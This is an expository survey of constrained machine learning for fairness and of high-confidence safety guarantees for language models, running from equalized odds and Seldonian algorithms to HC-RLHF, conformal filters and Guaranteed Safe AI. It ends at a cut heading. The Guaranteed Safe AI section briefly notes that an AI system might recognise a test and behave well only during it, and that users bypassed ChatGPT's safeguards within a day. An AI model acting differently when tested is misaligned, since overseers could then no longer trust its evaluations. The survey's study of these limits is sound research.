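Equalized odds applies the same rule separately to each true outcome:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y) for every group a, and for y = 0 and y = 1

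*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds because demographic parity has two flaws. A bank can satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other, which may happen by accident when it has little data on the second group. Demographic parity can also forbid perfect decisions. If 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay, a bank that approves exactly those people violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds. The paper also offered a weaker version, *equal opportunity*, which applies the equalized odds condition only to people who would repay.

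All these definitions use only the group, the outcome and the decision. Hardt and colleagues proved that no test of this kind can distinguish certain situations that people might judge very differently, because the same statistics can arise from different causes.

### Putting the limit into training

A rule of thumb in US employment law says that the selection rate for one group should be at least 80% of the rate for another. It is awkward to train on, because a tiny change in a classifier's parameters usually changes no decisions at all, so the approval rate gives the algorithm no slope to follow. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, limited a smoother quantity, the covariance between a person's group z and the distance d from the classifier's decision boundary, counted as positive on the approval side:

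| (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ) | ≤ c

For simple classifiers such as logistic regression, constraining the covariance makes the problem convex and easy to solve. Zafar and colleagues also reversed the problem, minimising the covariance while keeping the training loss within a set margin of the best achievable. That version follows a legal exception for "business necessity", which allows an employer only as much disparity as its needs require.

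The covariance can be zero even when two groups' approval rates are far apart. Suppose nine in ten people in one group are 1 unit above the boundary and the tenth is 9 units below it, while the other group is the mirror image. The average distance from the boundary is zero in both groups, so the covariance is zero, but the classifier approves 90% of one group and 10% of the other.

Agarwal and colleagues kept the actual rates and set up a game between a learner and a multiplier player. Suppose two equally large groups apply for loans, and the learner's first classifier, trained only for accuracy, approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. The overall approval rate is 50%, so group 1 is 10 percentage points above it and group 2 is 10 percentage points below.

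1. The multiplier player has two multipliers for each group, one for a rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low. It adds each violation, times a step size η, to a running total θₖ, and then sets λₖ = B exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)), where B caps the sum of the multipliers. With η at 5 and B at 1, the multipliers on the two violated limits rise from 0.20 to 0.30, and the other two fall to 0.11.
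2. The algorithm converts the multipliers into prices on individual decisions. If a wrong decision costs 1, approving someone in group 1 now costs an extra 0.38, and approving someone in group 2 costs 0.38 less.
3. The learner trains a new classifier on these costs. The first one approved anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. If the data reveal people's groups, the new one requires about 69% in group 1 and 31% in group 2.

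This may overshoot, and the next round then moves the penalties back. The algorithm stops when neither player could gain much by changing its choice. It returns the whole collection of classifiers and picks one at random for each applicant. On four data sets, covering income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, the method generally matched or beat earlier ones. Almost all the methods substantially reduced the gaps with little loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger on the Dutch census data.

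*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) made the game practical for neural networks. It proved that a mixture never needs more than m + 1 models to handle m limits. It also showed that only the learner needs a gradient. The multiplier player only needs to check whether the classifier has broken the limit, so it can count real decisions while the learner trains on a smooth stand-in, called a *proxy constraint*. For example, if a classifier gives each of ten applicants a score of 0.49 and approves only those above 0.5, averaging the scores gives an approval rate of 49%, but nobody gets a loan. If both players used the average, the multiplier would not react to the actual rate of zero.

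Safe RLHF lacks this safeguard because it uses the same cost model to train the language model and to adjust the multiplier. A developer could instead ask people to label a sample of answers in each round, and raise the multiplier according to the share they judge harmful.

*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), a longer treatment by Cotter's group, applies the same approach to any limit on how often a classifier outputs yes or no. One example is a limit on *churn*, the share of decisions that change when a company replaces an old model. This limit has much the same purpose as the KL penalty in RLHF, but with an explicit threshold. Cotter and colleagues left open whether limits met in training would hold for new people. Seldonian algorithms address this problem with a held-out test.

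### Limits that contradict each other

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label implied the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be correct, because four quantities obey a fixed relation:

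FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV is the share of high-risk labels that prove correct, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. In the COMPAS data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If 65% of high-risk labels are correct in both groups and the program misses 35% of reoffenders in each, the formula gives false positive rates of 36% and 22%. Equalising them would require making the labels less reliable for one group or missing more of its reoffenders.

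Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked for *calibration*, meaning that of the people given a score of 0.7, 70% reoffend in each group. They also asked that people who reoffend have the same average score x in both groups, and that people who do not have the same average score y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its reoffending rate p, so

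p x + (1 − p) y = p, or equivalently (1 − p) y = p (1 − x)

Two groups with different values of p can both satisfy this only if prediction is perfect (y = 0 and x = 1). Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal rates.

These theorems don't rule out constrained training, but someone has to decide which inequality to accept before the algorithm can run. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees become empty if a user imposes fairness definitions that contradict each other.

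### A fair limit that does harm

Even a single, achievable limit may hurt the people it is meant to protect. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, followed what happens to borrowers after the decision. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a borrower whose chance of repaying is ρ can expect a change of

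75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

A loan helps a borrower on average only if ρ, the probability of repayment, is above 67%. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at 80%, so a profit-seeking bank turns away borrowers between 67% and 80% even though a loan would help them on average. Pressure to lend more to a disadvantaged group does good when it gets loans to these borrowers, but lending to people below 67% leaves them worse off on average.

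Demographic parity can make a bank lend so freely to a disadvantaged group that the group's average credit score falls. This can happen when the group is small, because the bank must lend to the same share of both groups and loses less by making bad loans to a few people than by refusing good customers in the larger group. Liu and colleagues ran their model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The average score of black borrowers fell under demographic parity, but not under equal opportunity or plain profit maximisation. When they assumed that a default costs the bank ten times what a repaid loan earns, the bank lent so cautiously that demographic parity no longer lowered the average.

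Liu and colleagues assumed the point gains and losses, and in their model being refused a loan did people no harm. They also found that parity does harm in fewer cases if the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, and such underestimation is one of the usual reasons for imposing parity. Their alternative was to maximise the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. This is still a constrained problem, but the objective is now the outcome that parity was meant to achieve. It also requires a reliable forecast of how loans affect people, which banks may not have.

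Research on fair classification continued after both results. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026), on the trade-off between equalized odds and usefulness, cites the method of Agarwal and colleagues. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues.

### Training for the worst-served group

Another approach tries to make the worst-served group as well off as possible, without limiting the gap between groups. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, credit this principle to the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to society as a whole. They knew the work on equalized odds and calibration, but wanted a method for speech recognition and text prediction, where companies often do not know users' race or accent. Fairness research had thus begun to move away from protected groups before the principle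 reached alignment.

"Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" describes a way to protect every group above a certain size at once, without group labels. If the smallest group makes up a share α of users, training minimises the worst average loss over all reweightings of the data within a chi-squared distance of (1/α − 1)². For a group of 10%, that distance is 81, which is large enough to include the reweighting that leaves only that group. In practice, the algorithm ignores every example whose loss is below a cutoff and squares the excess for the others. With a cutoff of 1, losses of 0.8, 1.5 and 3 count as 0, 0.25 and 4.

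Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on a program that suggests the next word. They trained it on 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English, and asked online workers to retype other tweets with its help. For the African-American English tweets, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers willing to keep using the program rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the other tweets. The workers were copying assigned text, so they may not have reacted as real speakers would. Hashimoto and colleagues also warned against using the method for loans or criminal justice, since the examples with high losses may be errors or attempts to manipulate the system, rather than examples from groups that have suffered discrimination.

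Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, returned to known groups but broadened what a group could be. One of theirs consisted of photographs of waterbirds on land. Ordinary training had learned to recognise the background instead of the bird, so it often got these wrong. Their method gives each group g a share q_g of the training weight and updates it by the group's loss:

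q_g ← q_g exp(η × loss_g), rescaled so that the shares add up to 1

If two groups start at 50% each with losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 1, the second group's share rises to 73%. Agarwal's multiplier player uses the same kind of update.

At first the method achieved little, because large networks can fit their training data perfectly. Every group then has almost no loss, which leaves little basis for weighting one group more than another. The method worked once Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early or heavily penalised large parameters. The table gives accuracy on new data, first on average and then for the worst group.

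| Task | Ordinary training | Extra weight on small groups | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 97.0%, 63.7% | 95.1%, 88.0% | 93.5%, 91.4% |
| Hair colour in photographs | 94.9%, 47.8% | 92.9%, 83.3% | 92.9%, 88.9% |
| Whether two sentences agree | 82.8%, 66.4% | 81.2%, 64.8% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

Fixed weights did nearly as well on the images but failed on the sentences. Sagawa and colleagues give a small example in which the best achievable worst-group loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights results in a worst-group loss of 1.0. This happens because of the same kind of dent that prevented any fixed fine from selecting the taxi's third speed.

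### Groups among the people who give feedback

RLHF usually pools everyone's comparisons into one reward model, which favours the majority. Suppose a chatbot can give response A, worth 1 to the 90% majority and 0 to the 10% minority, or response B, worth 0.7 and 0.6. The averages are

A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

B: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.69

so average reward picks A. A worst-group rule compares 0 with 0.6 and picks B. A floor of 0.5 for every group also picks B, because A breaks it. The two rules differ if the chatbot may vary its answers. The floor then allows A one time in six, which leaves the minority with exactly 0.5, whereas the worst-group rule still gives B every time.

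*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single reward model must misrepresent groups whose preferences differ. With two groups, the minimum error for each is proportional to the other group's share of the population, so it is nine times as large for a 10% minority as for a 90% majority. The paper calls this an impossibility result, but it is a lower bound on the error, which can be small if the groups mostly agree.

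They then trained a small GPT-2 model on film reviews with two simulated groups. The majority wanted positive reviews of any length, while the minority wanted short reviews of any tone. Short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups, but the model trained on pooled preferences produced very positive reviews without favoring short ones. Pooling can therefore fail a minority even when its preferences don't conflict with the majority's.

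Their remedy first sorts people by their comparisons. The algorithm alternates between estimating which of several reward models best explains each person's choices and refitting the models to those estimates. It then trains the language model on

max over π of [ min over k of E[rₖ(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

where rₖ is the reward model of group k. This is constrained learning in a different form. As Cotter and colleagues had pointed out, maximising the worst value is the same as requiring every group to reach some level t and raising t as far as possible. *MPO* (2025) makes a related connection, showing that the max-min objective generalises training on a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that adapt. It judges both approaches to have practical limitations and proposes to combine preferences after training.

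The rule's resemblance to Hashimoto's work is weak evidence that Chakraborty and colleagues borrowed it. They credit social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, and the economist Amartya Sen, and researchers could reach the same formula from Sen's work as from Rawls's.

The constant that comparisons do not determine also causes a problem here, because it can differ between groups. If 1 were added to all the minority's scores, response A would be worth 1 to both groups, response B would be worth 0.7 to the majority and 1.6 to the minority, and the worst-group rule would switch to A. For the rule to be meaningful, developers must first put the groups' scores on a common scale, which they cannot determine from the comparisons.

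*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) avoids this difficulty by training the language model directly on comparisons, without a reward model. It minimises the worst group's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts that group's choices and depends only on differences between answers. The algorithm shifts weight towards groups with high losses, as Sagawa's does, and here the two are so similar that independent invention is unlikely. Hashimoto and colleagues would have recognised its weakness. A group that answers by tossing coins has an average loss of at least log 2, about 0.69, however well the model is trained, so it can draw weight away from people whose wishes the model could learn.

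### Multicalibration

In 2017, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed *multicalibration*, which requires predictions to be calibrated in every one of a large collection of overlapping groups. For each group G and each predicted value v,

| E[ Y − v | the prediction is v and the person is in G ] | ≤ α

An algorithm can calibrate predictions across groups by repeatedly finding a group where they are off and correcting them there. Each correction reduces the total squared error, so the process must end. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibrated scores generally cannot also have equal averages across groups for people with the same outcome.

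Gianluca Detommaso, Aaron Roth and colleagues applied multicalibration to language models in 2024, to make a model's stated confidence more reliable. Suppose a chatbot claims to be 80% sure of each answer and is right 80% of the time. Two thirds of the questions are about geography, where it is right 90% of the time, and the rest are about drug doses, where it is right 60% of the time. Its confidence is accurate overall but dangerously high for doses. Multicalibration corrects confidence within each group of questions, so it would lower the chatbot's confidence about doses to 60%. The researchers formed the groups by clustering similar prompts and by asking the model yes-or-no questions about them. The method was clearly adopted from fairness research, though its purpose changed from fairness to reliability.

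Roth had also worked on fairness across many overlapping groups in 2018, in an extension of Agarwal's method. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), Natalie Collina, Roth and colleagues showed that a user can get almost as good advice from several competing AI models with the wrong goals as from one perfectly aligned model, provided that some weighted average of the models' goals is close to the user's own. For example, the biases of two shopping assistants might cancel out if each favours its own maker's products, but not if both favour higher spending. The paper cites the 2018 reward modelling agenda and work on AI debate, so its link to alignment is direct. Its link to multicalibration is looser, since its main tool is a game between models.

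### What open-ended text leaves undefined

Alignment research mostly did not adopt error-rate parity or the focus on legally protected groups. A lender makes a yes-or-no decision about a known applicant and later learns whether the person repaid, but a chatbot asked to improve a cover letter has thousands of acceptable answers, and no later event shows which was right. The relevant group is also unclear, because the answer could be unfair to the person asking or to the people it describes. If a reward model grades the answers, its biases also distort the measurement of fairness.

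Two 2025 studies found demographic biases in reward models. Joel Mire and colleagues found that reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on text in African-American English than on text in mainstream American English, and tended to give the African-American English text lower scores. Kefan Song and colleagues compared reward models' scores for expert-written text linked to different demographic groups. Every model they tested showed statistically significant differences between groups, although the more accurate models tended to be fairer. Both studies measured unfairness in finished reward models rather than limiting it during training.

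The old definitions still work where a chatbot makes a yes-or-no decision, such as screening a job applicant or refusing a request. Suppose it refuses 2% of harmless questions written in one dialect and 6% of those written in another. Equalized odds would require it to close that gap, and a developer could enforce this with a multiplier, given labels for dialect and harm. Chouldechova's formula also implies that if the share of harmful questions differed between the dialects, the chatbot could not have equal error rates for both and also make refusals that were equally likely to be correct, unless it made no mistaken refusals or caught no harmful questions.

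## What became of high-probability guarantees?

Many methods for fair classification check fairness constraints only on the training data, and a model that satisfies them for last year's applicants may not do so for next year's. Seldonian algorithms address this by testing each solution on data not used in training and returning nothing if it fails. Philip Thomas, who had led the work that proposed these algorithms, brought the idea to language models in 2025. By then, statisticians had built nearly the same high-probability guarantee from older tools, and other alignment researchers were trying to prove much stronger ones. All of these guarantees weaken when people use a system differently from how they used it during testing.

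### How a Seldonian algorithm works

Philip Thomas's group named the Seldonian framework after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Its constraint, Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ, requires that an algorithm a, given data D, have at most a δ chance of returning a solution with too much of the undesirable behaviour that g measures. If a university wants the false negative rates for men and women to differ by at most 0.1, g is the size of the gap minus 0.1. One of the group's algorithms lets the user type in such a formula.

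The algorithms that Thomas and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019 share a three-stage design.

1. The algorithm splits the data into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. *Candidate selection* uses D₁ to find one solution that scores well on the main objective and also looks likely to pass the coming test. The algorithm knows the test's formula, so it can predict how much room the candidate will need.
3. The *safety test* uses D₂ to compute an upper bound on g, a figure that the true value exceeds with probability at most δ. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

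As in safe policy improvement, the guarantee depends on testing only a single candidate on D₂.

A refusal can mean that there is too little data or that the user has asked for something impossible, such as satisfying several contradictory definitions of fairness. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the group's plain-language account, also explains that δ cannot be zero because no finite data set can rule out all harm, so an algorithm that required certainty would never return a solution. Returning no solution is safe only if whatever is already in use is acceptable.

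### How much data the test needs

For costs between 0 and 1, the safety test can use *Hoeffding's inequality*, which holds whatever the shape of the data. With n independent test cases, the following is true with probability at least 1 − δ:

true average cost ≤ measured average + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With 2,000 held-out prompts and δ at 0.05, the margin is √(3.00/4,000), or about 0.027. If the limit is 0.05, a chatbot with a measured cost of 0.02 passes, because its upper bound is 0.047. A chatbot with a measured cost of 0.03 fails even though 0.03 is below the limit. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

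A t-test usually gives a much smaller margin. If 2% of the answers have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0, its margin is about 0.005. But the test assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if it relies on such reasonable but false assumptions.

The approximation is worst for rare harms. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 2,000 answers will contain no harmful ones about 13.5% of the time. Every measured cost is then zero, so the standard deviation is zero and the t-test puts the upper bound at zero. The chatbot would therefore pass any limit, however strict, at least 13.5% of the time, even though the user had asked for an error rate of 5%.

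An exact calculation avoids this error but shows how much data rare harms require. If a model does harm with probability p, the chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For that chance to fall to 5%, n must be about 3/p. A 5% limit on p therefore requires 59 harmless answers, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 trillion for the second limit, because its margin does not shrink when harm is rare.

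### Grades, fairness and insulin

Thomas and colleagues first tested the framework on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their grade averages over three semesters from nine entrance exams. They counted predictions as unfair if they were too high on average for one gender and too low for the other. A higher average prediction for women was acceptable if women did get higher grades. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of roughly 0.3 points on a four-point scale. Two versions of the Seldonian algorithm kept the gap within 0.05, with approximately 95% confidence, and always found a solution.

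In the second experiment, algorithms predicted whether a student's average would be above 3.0, under five definitions of fairness applied one at a time, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Fairlearn, based on the game devised by Agarwal and colleagues, and the Fairness Constraints method of Zafar and colleagues each often violated at least one definition. Over 250 trials, only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five. They lost little accuracy, but returned no solution when data were scarce.

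Part of that result reflects what each method was built to do. Fairness Constraints limits a covariance, which can be zero while approval rates are far apart, so the lack of a held-out test does not explain all of its failures. The comparison shows that a user with an unusual definition of fairness needs a flexible method. It is weaker evidence of how much the safety test adds when a method already limits the right quantity.

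The third experiment better isolated the effect of the safety constraint. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and too much can cause dangerously low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues had algorithms adjust the rule for calculating the dose, using a detailed simulator of human metabolism. The ordinary algorithm was much like the Seldonian one without the constraint, and its reward already included a penalty for low blood sugar. It still often chose rules that made low blood sugar more common, because it picked whichever rule looked best in limited data. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial rule with between one and five months of data. The group presented the experiments as proof of principle and warned against using either algorithm on patients without further work.

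### The safety test reaches language models

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Yaswanth Chittepu, Blossom Metevier and colleagues added the safety test to Safe RLHF, the method that trains a chatbot with separate models of helpfulness and harm. Philip Thomas was one of the authors, so this is adoption with a direct link. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts for the test and trains on the others under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

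average cost + K × (standard deviation of the costs) ≤ τ

K = 4t/√B + 2t′/√n

B is the number of examples in each training step, n is the number of test prompts, and t and t′ are values from the t-distribution, both about 1.3 when δ is 0.1. For instance, with 64 examples per step, 4,000 test prompts and a standard deviation of 5, training aims for an average cost about 3.4 below the limit, while the test requires only about 0.1 below it. The larger margin in training is needed because training tends to favour models that look safe only on the training data. Dai and colleagues had set their margin by hand, lowering the threshold from 0 to −3. HC-RLHF calculates its margin, although the factors 4 and 2 in the formula were chosen by experiment.

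Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared their HC-RLHF version of Llama with a Safe RLHF version on 100 new prompts. It judged the HC-RLHF answers more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It judged them more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, with 25 ties, a difference close to what chance could produce. On prompts from eight categories of harm, such as crime and privacy, HC-RLHF won 28% of comparisons and lost 17%.

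The HC-RLHF experiments also tested the guarantee by training the smallest model 30 times on resampled data, with δ, the allowed failure rate, set to 0.1. None of the 30 models was unsafe according to the cost model. If the runs had been independent, this result would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, which only just supports the stated 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the pessimistic training alone may have kept the models safe. In a separate comparison under five increasingly strict limits, Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. Each method had only one run per limit.

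The guarantee covers the average score that a learned cost model gives to answers, for prompts like those in the test. As in Safe RLHF, very safe answers can offset a few seriously harmful ones in that average. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train on the average of the worst outcomes instead, and let users choose how cautious the model should be without retraining it. A developer could limit the same quantity in a safety test, but would have far fewer relevant examples because only the worst answers count.

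The cost model is a bigger weakness. Chittepu and colleagues trained it only on comparisons of which answer is more harmful, and left out the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Comparisons alone cannot set a threshold between the two, so although HC-RLHF can guarantee with 90% confidence that the modeled cost is below zero, zero does not correspond to a known level of harm.

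This would be fairly easy to fix. A developer could have reviewers label the answers to the 2,000 test prompts as harmful or harmless, and apply the safety test to those labels. The cost model would still guide training, but the guarantee would depend only on the reviewers' judgement and the choice of prompts.

### The same guarantee from statistics

Statisticians reached a similar method by another route. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, start with a finished model and adjust a setting, such as the score above which a filter blocks an answer. They want the chosen setting's error rate, or *risk* R, to satisfy

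Pr( R ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

where α is the limit. Apart from notation, this is the Seldonian constraint. If no setting passes, the method also declines to return one.

The main difference is that Learn then Test can try many settings on the same data, provided it accounts for the repeated testing. With 20 filter settings, 2,000 labelled answers and δ at 0.05, the simplest correction gives each setting a twentieth of δ, which increases Hoeffding's margin from 0.027 to 0.039. A better way is to test the settings in an order fixed in advance, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. This needs no correction, because the method can return an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, and the probability of that is at most δ.

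Angelopoulos and colleagues do not seem to have taken any of this from Thomas's group. The October 2022 version of their paper lists 73 references, none to Seldonian work. It traces the approach to research on tolerance regions in the 1940s and to methods for testing many hypotheses at once. Both groups use an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, which probably explains the resemblance.

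They warn that their guarantees apply only across the whole population: "All the errors may occur in one pathological bin". A filter could let through harmful answers 2% of the time overall but 20% of the time for the tenth of users who write in one dialect. Someone using a Seldonian algorithm can set a separate limit for that group if enough of the data come from it.

*Conformal prediction*, an older method related to Learn then Test, gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. From 2023, researchers including Victor Quach, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto adapted it to language models. One approach splits an answer into claims and deletes those with low confidence scores.

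*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of filter on medical answers from GPT-3.5, limiting the share of the remaining claims that were false. That share is hard to control because a stricter filter can raise it. If an answer contains three true claims and one false claim, deleting two true claims raises the false share from 25% to 50%. The paper's method kept the share at or below every limit tested, and retained at least as many true claims as Learn then Test did.

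Conformal methods could retain more partly because their guarantee is weaker. They keep the error within a limit only on average over the data sets they might have received. In the simplest case, they do this by adding one imaginary failure to the data. With 40 harmful answers among 2,000, the estimate is 41/2,001, or about 0.0205, compared with Hoeffding's bound of 0.047. But with a limit of 0.05, half of all data sets could lead to a harm rate of 0.10 if the other half led to zero. A Seldonian algorithm with δ at 0.05 allows a rate above the limit for at most one data set in twenty, though it does not restrict how far above the limit that rate can be.

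Prinster and colleagues also use the method to choose how far a new policy may depart from a safe old one. They cap the ratio between the two policies' probabilities at β and rescale:

π_β(a|x) ∝ min( π_new(a|x), β π_old(a|x) )

The algorithm starts with a very small β, which reproduces the old policy, and raises it until the estimated risk would exceed the limit. For example, if the old policy gives an answer one time in 1,000 and the new one gives it 50 times in 1,000, a β of 10 caps it at 10 times in 1,000 before rescaling. This cap is much like the quantilizer's, except that the algorithm sets it from data. The cap also keeps the importance weights from growing too large. The algorithm can still use an unsafe new policy in a weakened form, whereas a Seldonian algorithm would reject it outright.

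Prinster and colleagues tested their policy method on a 14-million-parameter language model that proposed artificial sequences in a task designed to resemble a problem in molecular biology. Without control, more than 80% of the proposals were soon unusable. Moderate control slightly improved the best result, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. This is some evidence that limits need not reduce performance, but we can learn little from it about harmful answers from chatbots. Prinster and colleagues cite both the 2015 work on safe policy improvement and the *Science* paper, and discuss the differences at length. The citations show that they knew the Seldonian work, but not that they adopted it, since they built their method from conformal tools.

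Other recent methods filter the output of language models. *MultiRisk* (2025) applies several limits in sequence, such as limits on harmfulness and uncertainty. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) limits how often accepted answers contain made-up facts, and keeps sampling until there is enough data to tell whether the limit is achievable for a given input. A finding that it is not achievable resembles "No Solution Found", but applies to a single question instead of a whole model.

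### Failures too rare to sample

None of this makes it easier to certify that a harm happens less than once in a million answers. Some alignment researchers have therefore tried to estimate such probabilities without waiting for failures. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied how to do this for outputs too rare to find by random sampling. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues worked on forecasting rare behaviour, which matters because a company tests a model on far fewer questions than its customers will ask.

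Importance sampling, which safe policy improvement used to judge new policies, can help here too. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer one time in a million, and that testers build a version that gives the same harmful answers one time in 100. In 10,000 samples, that version produces about 100 harmful answers, each 10,000 times less likely under the real model. The estimated rate is

100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = 1 in a million

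*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of harmful outputs more efficiently by sampling from an altered version of the model, and proposes using the estimate to guide decisions about model release. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million answers to find as many harmful ones as this method does. However, the altered version may not produce every kind of harm that the real model does, and the estimate leaves out any kind that is missing.

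Another method searches for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so testers can calculate the probability of a complete answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the possible answers to a prompt as a tree and explores the most promising branches first. If the search finds three different harmful answers with probabilities of four, two and one in ten million, the probability of a harmful answer is at least seven in ten million. This bound needs no large sample and has no statistical error, as long as the three answers really are harmful.

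But the search gives only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, and a safety test needs an upper bound. The search can prove that a model is too dangerous to release, but a search that finds nothing is little evidence of safety, because the harmful answers may be on branches it never reached. An estimate from importance sampling is more useful for a release decision, but it lacks the Seldonian guarantee about how often it will be wrong.

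### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious programme aims to prove that a system is safe instead of testing samples of its behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. It notes that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Stuart Russell, whose work Thomas's group had cited on the problem of human values, co-wrote the paper.

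Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces evidence that others can check, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in that world model. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather and other drivers, and the specification would be a ranked set of rules.

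Seldonian algorithms rely on data instead of a world model. This makes them much easier to use, but their guarantees cover only situations like those in the data. A world model can include situations that nobody has yet observed, though the guarantee is then only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the public to help decide what level of risk is acceptable, whereas a Seldonian algorithm uses whatever definition of acceptable risk its user supplies.

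Their paper suggests a way around the three-million-sample problem. If two safeguards each fail at most one time in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most one time in a million. Certifying each safeguard takes only about 3,000 tests without a failure. But independence is a strong assumption. It may be reasonable for a car's camera and its radar, but two language models that check a chatbot's answers may have learned from similar text and be fooled by the same trick.

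Proofs also have limits. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many harmless texts. The theorem does not apply to a chatbot with a maximum reply length, because a finite list could classify every possible reply, but nobody could write that list. The more immediate obstacle for a verifier is usually that people cannot define harm precisely.

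The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme designed by David Dalrymple and funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 with a machine learning strand, under which £18 million was to go to a non-profit that would develop the necessary AI, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. ARIA cancelled that strand in 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the required abilities anyway.

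The programme moved the money into software tools for writing and checking proofs. In May 2026 its new director, Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The plan starts with cybersecurity and runs to the end of 2027. The original plan was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme concentrates on making society more resilient.

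This is a retreat from guaranteeing the behaviour of AI systems in general to using AI to produce things that people can guarantee. It makes sense because a programmer can state exactly what a firewall must block, but nobody has managed to state exactly what makes a conversation harmful. Even so, Ammann points out that when machines write and check the proofs, people's trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which they still have to inspect themselves.

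### When the inputs change

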